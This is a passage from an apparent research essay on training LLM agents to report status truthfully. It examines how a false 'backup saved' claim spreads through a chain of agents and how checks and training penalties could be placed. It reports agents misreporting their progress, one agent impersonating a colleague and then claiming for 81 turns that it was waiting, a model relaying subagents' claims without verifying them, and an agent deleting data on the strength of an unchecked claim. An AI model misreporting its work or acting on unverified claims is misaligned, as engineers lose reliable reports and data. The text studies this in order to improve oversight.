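The closest direct case is a voice assistant from Alibaba. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes training it with GRPO in simulated services. After each conversation, an evaluator uses recorded tool errors and state changes to check the final database, reject unauthorised changes, and test whether the assistant followed rules such as reporting status truthfully. Breaking a rule counts against the assistant even if the final state is correct. On one benchmark, task success was 82.0%, up from 78.4% for the previous release, but the training changed in other ways too, so this gain doesn't show what the truthfulness check contributed.

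*Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) trains agents using their own progress estimates, but it makes those estimates in hindsight and judges them by how the run ended. Neither study isolates the effect of penalising each false status message.

The set-up that Wang and colleagues used on τ²-bench would be a good base for an experiment that does, because it already requires regular reports and can check them by replay. Researchers could replace the stage tag with questions about particular facts, such as whether the customer's data connection is on, and allow "not checked" as an answer. They could then train copies of one model on the same tasks in four ways:

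| Version | Reports | Message score |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | Optional | None |
| Penalty | Optional | A deduction for each false report |
| Penalty and duty | Compulsory at fixed points | The same deduction, with a small charge for "not checked" |
| Random control | Compulsory at fixed points | The same charge, and deductions at random with the same average size |

The last version would show whether the agent responds to the truth of its reports or only to being penalised. The researchers should test the agent on new tasks and count false, missing and "not checked" reports separately. They should also record task success and the number of checks the agent makes before each report. Some tools should fail silently, and the scored questions should leave some status messages uncovered.

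Each version needs several training runs, because results can vary between runs of the same method. Detecting a drop in the share of false reports from 15% to 10% would take about 680 independent reports per version, and more if errors cluster within runs.

According to the derivation, the optional-report version will send fewer false messages partly by sending fewer messages overall, while the compulsory version will check more often. If the optional version keeps reporting just as much, silence is less of a danger than the derivation implies. If the compulsory version answers the scored questions accurately but still makes false claims elsewhere, the agent has learned only to fill in the form correctly, and the engineer still can't rely on its other messages.

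## How an early false claim spreads through a chain of agents

Suppose three agents share the migration, instead of one agent doing all of it as before. A backup agent runs the script and reports to a migration agent, which plans and carries out the change to the database. A reporting agent reads the migration agent's account and writes an update for the engineers. As before, the script fails silently and leaves an empty file.

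| Agent | What it has to go on | What it writes | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup agent | Script output that shows no error | "backup saved" | Ends its assignment |
| Migration agent | The words "backup saved" | "Backup in place, so the old column can go" | Copies the addresses and deletes the column |
| Reporting agent | The migration agent's account | "All customer data was backed up before the migration" | Sends the update to the engineers |

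The reporting agent gives the engineers the most confident version of the claim, although it has the least information about the backup. Unlike the backup agent, it didn't see the script's output, and it doesn't even have the name of the backup file.

### Repetition, reliance and loss of evidence

A false claim can spread through a chain in three ways: repetition, reliance and loss of evidence. In repetition, another agent restates the claim. In reliance, an agent acts on the claim. In loss of evidence, the information that could refute the claim disappears or no longer reaches the agents that use the claim.

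Each can happen without the others. A status page might repeat "backup saved" for a week while nobody acts on it. The migration agent might delete the column without mentioning the backup. A clean-up job might delete the script's log before anyone reads the message.

The remedies differ too. To fix repetition, someone has to send a correction to every reader who has a copy of the claim. A correction can't undo reliance, because the column is already gone. Loss of evidence does no damage by itself, but it makes a false claim harder to catch, as when an overnight job overwrites the empty file.

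Agents also tend to change a claim as they repeat it. Suppose the backup agent had truthfully written "the backup script finished without an error". If the migration agent shortens that to "backup saved", it has turned a true statement into a false one.

Agents can also fail to use evidence that is in full view. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, even though two observations in the record showed what had gone wrong.

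The same study examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The error behind a failure entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response to the flag removed the error.

These figures leave out runs in which an agent noticed an error and recovered, so they can't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general. A language model also did the annotation, and most of the tasks involved answering questions rather than changing live systems. Still, the figures suggest that keeping the evidence is not enough, and that some agent or program must be responsible for comparing it with the claim.

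### How the risk adds up

Suppose the agents on a long job make 20 claims, and each has a 2% chance of being false. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false claim is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

If a check catches 80% of false claims before anyone uses them, each claim has a 0.4% chance of being false and getting through. The chance that at least one false claim gets through is 1 − 0.996²⁰, or about 8%.

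Errors cluster within runs, as the wrong stage tags did, so independence is a poor assumption here. Suppose a tenth of all runs go badly, with each claim in them having a 20% chance of being false, and the other runs contain no errors. The average is still 2% per claim, but only about 10% of runs now contain false claims, with about four in each. The same check would lower the share of runs with an uncaught false claim only to about 6%, because it is likely to miss at least one when a run has several. It removes less than half of the risk in this example, compared with more than three-quarters if errors are independent.

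Agents in a chain also depend on each other's claims. *Maat* (2026), which proposes checks between agents, describes the usual method of multiplying success rates as useful only for intuition. When later agents reuse a wrong value, it can grow into a larger error. For example, an invented discount can become an incorrect invoice. In the migration, the empty file leads to three false messages, but only one was an independent mistake.

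This also makes agreement between agents weak evidence. Kurni (2026) points out in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* that several workers using the same wrong source may repeat its error, so a large majority can reflect a single mistake. If three agents each opened the backup file and had an independent 10% chance of misjudging it, all three would be wrong 0.1% of the time. If they instead relied on the backup agent's message, which had a 10% chance of being false, all three would be wrong 10% of the time.

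A checker that reads the script's output instead of opening the file will also accept the false claims that misled the agents, even if it is good at catching other errors.

### The Hallucination Snowball

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured what happens to errors that enter at the start of a chain. (A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact.) Their four agents wrote financial reports:

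- **Researcher:** extracts figures from company filings.
- **Analyst:** calculates changes and ratios from the Researcher's figures.
- **Writer:** turns the analysis into a report of 300–500 words.
- **Reviewer:** checks whether the report is consistent with itself.

Each agent received only the text from the agent before it, so the Reviewer couldn't compare the report with the filings. After the Researcher finished, a program altered 346 figures, two or three for each of 140 questions. It changed amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points.

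In Singh and Pawar's example, Boeing's cost of goods sold is misstated as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% increase. The Writer then describes "significant cost headwinds", and the Reviewer approves the analysis as well reasoned. By then, a reader would have to trace the error back through the Writer's interpretation and the Analyst's calculation to find the original mistake.

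The errors became harder to detect along the chain. GPT-4o, working without the filings, spotted 72.0% of them in the Researcher's text but only 50.9% in the Reviewer's. The detection rate of a program that compared the numbers with reference values fell from 91.9% to 67.1%. In the final text, 23.7% of the errors were missed by both methods.

Some of that decline may occur because the Writer left out the altered figure, so the detector had nothing to flag. In another experiment without any checks, only 60.7% of the altered figures were still present at the end. A missed detection therefore doesn't always mean that a hidden error remains.

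### Checks at hand-offs and checks at the end

The other experiment compared three versions of the chain, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had no checks. Another had a program that compared the figures with reference values after the last agent finished. The third ran the same kind of program at every hand-off and passed corrections to the next agent.

| | No check | Check at the end | Check at each hand-off |
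|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of hallucinations | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The hand-off checks added about 0.9 seconds per chain, and only one of their 266 interventions rejected a correct value. The lower quality score came mainly from gaps in the reports. In 87 cases, the check blocked a false figure but the next agent did not supply the correct one. The scoring also favoured fluent errors, because it measured internal consistency without checking the figures against the true values.

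These results also show that errors clustered in some reports. If each altered figure had survived independently of the others, about 11% of the reports without checks would have contained no altered figures, but 18.6% contained none.

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether a developer checks at all. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the versions differed in more than timing. The check at the end could detect errors, but no agent could then correct the report, so its 2.3-point advantage over no check is probably due to chance. A fairer comparison would have sent the flagged reports back for revision. The earlier detection test suggests this could help, since the program still detected about two-thirds of the errors in the final text.

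The unfair comparison is fairly realistic for the migration, though. A reviewer can return a financial report to its writer, but an engineer who finds at the end that the backup is empty can't restore the deleted column. Late checks are weak in both the comparison and the migration because nobody can act on what they find.

### Why the escape rates do not give the survival rate

Singh and Pawar also calculate an escape rate for each hand-off, meaning the share of errors that its check missed. The rates were 24.6% after the Researcher, 48.3% after the Analyst and 89.3% after the Writer. Their model multiplies these to predict how many errors survive all three checks:

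0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%

This matches none of the measured survival rates. The closest is 16.2%, from the chain with checks at every hand-off. The paper attributes the difference to changes in how agents write numbers, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B", which can cause a check to miss an error.

A more basic problem is that each published detection rate is a share of all 346 errors, including those an earlier check had already caught. Multiplying escape rates works only if each one covers just the errors that got past the earlier checks.

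The check after the Researcher caught 75.4% of the errors (about 261), and all three checks together caught 76.9% (about 266), so the checks after the Analyst and the Writer caught only about five more. About 80 errors, or 23%, got past every check. The final survival rate was lower than 23%, probably because agents left out some of the uncaught figures, as they did in the chain without checks.

The 89.3% escape rate is easy to misread because it includes errors that were no longer in the text when the Writer had finished. Only about a quarter of the altered figures remained by then, so even a perfect check would have had an "escape rate" of about 75%. The actual check flagged 10.7% of all the errors, which could be more than 40% of those still present.

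Singh and Pawar's advice to check the original figures first is still sound, because that check caught nearly all the errors that any check caught. But a developer shouldn't use the three rates to predict how many errors would survive a longer chain.

The results also cover only planted errors in financial figures, with reference values available and agents working in sequence. Status claims differ because a checker may still be able to refute them later by inspecting the environment. For example, even after thirty hand-offs, a checker can open a backup file and find it empty, provided that nobody has overwritten it and the messages still identify it. If someone has overwritten it, the checker needs a snapshot or another way to recover the past state.

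### A chain in which errors shrink

Errors don't always grow as agents pass them on. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three models answer the same question in turn. The topics included photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each model saw the original question and all the earlier answers. The researchers split every answer into separate claims and scored the whole answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more unsupported or false content.

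In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. The researchers also matched claims between consecutive answers to find out what happened to them:

| What happened to the claim | Share of transitions |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| The error stayed | 21.3% |
| The error became weaker | 19.4% |
| The next agent deleted the claim | 11.4% |
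| The error became stronger | 7.3% |
| The next agent overcorrected or otherwise transformed the claim | 5.4% |

The agents thus corrected false claims much more often than they amplified them. But accuracy against the reference facts fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, because the agents also removed some good information.

Part of the improvement seems to come from which model went last. The published averages imply a fixed order in the main tests, with GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 next and LLaMA-3-70B last in the longer chains. LLaMA's overall average matches the final score of those chains to six decimal places. A lower final score could therefore mean that the chain corrected errors, or simply that LLaMA scored better than GPT-5.3.

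A separate test that varied the order helps distinguish these explanations. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it answered first, while chains that ended with it had final scores of 0.326 and 0.338, so seeing earlier answers seems to help. But chains that ended with LLaMA reached 0.263 and 0.271, so the choice of model matters too.

*The Hallucination Snowball* and *Hallucination Cascade* disagree less than their titles suggest. Even without checks, about 39% of the altered figures in the financial chain had disappeared by the end. The agents in Jamshidi and colleagues' study were better placed to recover from errors, because they could see the original question and were asked to produce a better answer to it.

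The agents in this study could also use general knowledge. A model may be able to state from its training where photosynthesis takes place, but not whether a particular backup file is empty. The study's correction rate is therefore a poor guide to how often agents would correct a false "backup saved". Without access to the file, another agent can word the message more cautiously but can't check whether it's true.

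Deleting claims is also riskier in status messages. If the backup agent warns that "the file may be incomplete" and the migration agent leaves this out of its account, the account contains fewer doubtful statements, but the engineers don't see the warning that would have made them stop.

### Where to check the backup

With three agents, as with one, the check belongs between the backup report and the migration, before any other agent has relied on the claim.

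The check has to test what the next step needs. *Maat* distinguishes a message with the right structure from one that meets the rules of the task, since a correctly formatted payment can still be for the wrong amount. Similarly, a program that confirms only that the backup agent filled in "status: done" doesn't test the backup itself. It should open the backup file, or restore it on a test server if the migration can't be undone.

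Slow tests make sense before irreversible actions and before any step that will destroy or replace the evidence. A final check is still useful because the reporting agent can introduce its own errors, such as writing that the migration lost no data when nobody has compared the old and new tables.

The hand-off can also include the evidence. Along with "backup saved", the program that runs the backup agent could pass on the file's location and size, the number of tables and the time of the check. These details should come from the tools, because an agent could get them wrong too. Singh and Pawar suggest that such structured hand-offs might prevent some errors from becoming hidden, but they didn't test them.

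### Who should pay for a relayed claim

Once the false claim is caught, a developer still has to decide which agent should receive the mismatch penalty in training. The backup agent wrote "backup saved", but the migration agent repeated it and may have been able to check it.

There is some evidence that current models pass on claims this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a review of the card's draft by another model, Claude Mythos 5. According to the review, internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and said it planned to analyse settings with several agents. Anthropic gave no rate, so this evidence doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

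The delegation experiment on OverclaimBench didn't score the subagents' reports, so it doesn't provide the missing rate. Smyth and colleagues note that Opus 5 appears not to use subagents unless explicitly asked.

Training research offers little guidance on how to divide the penalty. Training several agents requires dividing credit among them as well as over time, as Zhang notes in *From Reasoning to Agentic*. Another survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), found only two works out of 84 that assign a signal to individual messages, and only one of those explicitly estimates how a different message would have changed the result. The analysis below is therefore derived from the incentives, not from training results.

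Suppose the migration agent writes "the backup is saved" as a plain statement of fact. Three possible rules would charge different agents, depending on whether it could have opened the file:

| Rule | The migration agent could open the file | It could not open the file |
|---|---|---|
| Charge the originator | Backup agent pays | Backup agent pays |
| Charge a relayer who could have checked | Migration agent pays | Nobody pays |
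| Charge both, if the relayer could have checked | Both pay | Backup agent pays |

Penalizing only the originator of a false claim should encourage the agent closest to the evidence to open the file. But the migration agent then gains nothing by checking, even when a check would take a second and the next action is irreversible. The rule also fails if the backup agent truthfully wrote that the script had finished and the migration agent changed that to "backup saved". In that case, the migration agent originated the false claim and should take the penalty.

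If only the relayer is penalised, the backup agent never learns to check its own work. Where the relayer has no access to the file, neither agent is penalised. A developer who penalised the relayer anyway would be punishing it for something it couldn't verify, and might teach it to leave the backup out of its reports.

Penalizing both agents is the best of the three options for plain statements. The developer should score the backup agent's message when it sends it, even if the migration agent later catches the error. Otherwise a careless subagent would avoid most of its penalties when the relayer is good at catching errors. With a penalty of 0.5 and a relayer that catches 80% of false claims, a subagent penalized only for the errors that get through would receive an average penalty of 0.1 per false claim.

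The relayer's penalty may not be enough to make it check. Suppose the penalty is again 0.5 and opening the file lowers the relayer's reward by 0.02, perhaps because training deducts reward for extra steps. If the backup agent is wrong 10% of the time, checking avoids an average penalty of 0.05 and is worthwhile. If the backup agent is wrong only 2% of the time, checking avoids an average penalty of 0.01, which is less than the reward lost by opening the file. Better subagents therefore give the relayer less reason to check. For a step as serious as deleting the column, it is safer for the surrounding program to require the check.

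Penalizing both the agent that makes a false claim and the agents that repeat it can also multiply the penalty in a long chain. If ten agents repeat the backup agent's claim when they could have checked it, and all eleven lose 0.5, the team loses 5.5 over one empty file. Subtracting that total from a shared reward would discourage large teams and frequent messages, regardless of accuracy. Scoring each message separately avoids this. In many systems, all the agents are copies of one model, so the penalties all train that model. It learns to open the file after running a script that prints nothing, and to open it before repeating another agent's report.

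Before blaming anyone for a false claim, the developer has to establish where it came from, which can be difficult. Wang and colleagues analyzed failed runs and compared the earliest error they could find with the step that human annotators had marked as decisive, meaning one whose correction would have prevented the failure. In 37 of 88 runs, the earliest error came before the decisive step. In the migration, the earliest false claim is "backup saved", but stopping the migration agent before it deleted the column would also have saved the data.

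Sometimes no agent wrote the false statement. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter stopped the orchestrator and the surrounding program issued its own final answer. Penalizing any agent for that answer would have taught it nothing useful.

### "The subagent reports that the backup is saved"

The migration agent can avoid a mismatch by naming its source. "The subagent reports that the backup is saved" is true if the subagent did report that, even though the file is empty. The migration agent's record also supports the statement, because it contains the subagent's message. A mismatch penalty should therefore apply to the subagent's original claim and not to the migration agent's attribution.

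If the migration agent can't open the file, it should attribute the claim to its source. This tells the engineers where the claim came from without suggesting that anyone has confirmed it. An agent can always do this, so a developer could reasonably impose a small penalty when an agent without access repeats the claim as fact. That would encourage agents to name their sources without punishing them for not checking a file they can't open.

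An agent that can open the file could avoid checking it by putting "the subagent reports" in front of every claim, and it would never receive a mismatch penalty. Calling these statements false would be wrong, and would also discourage agents from saying where their information came from. It would be better to require the agent to report whether anyone has checked the file, with the same small penalty for "not checked" that would apply to its own work. "The subagent reports that the backup is saved; I have not opened the file" would then be honest, but the agent would still receive a small penalty if it could have opened the file.

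Attribution is also easy to lose. The reporting agent may shorten the sentence to "the backup is saved", which makes the claim false again. The reporting agent should be penalized for this change, because it could have kept the original wording without checking anything. The migration agent should not be penalized, since its own sentence was true.

An agent can attribute a claim correctly and still do serious damage by acting on it. The migration agent could write that the subagent reports a backup, admit that it hasn't looked, and delete the column anyway. Its mistake is relying on the unchecked report, so the developer should penalise the call that starts the migration. Under a rule like PROVE's for unsupported acceptances, the agent would lose reward for deleting the column without a tested backup, however carefully it had described what it didn't know.
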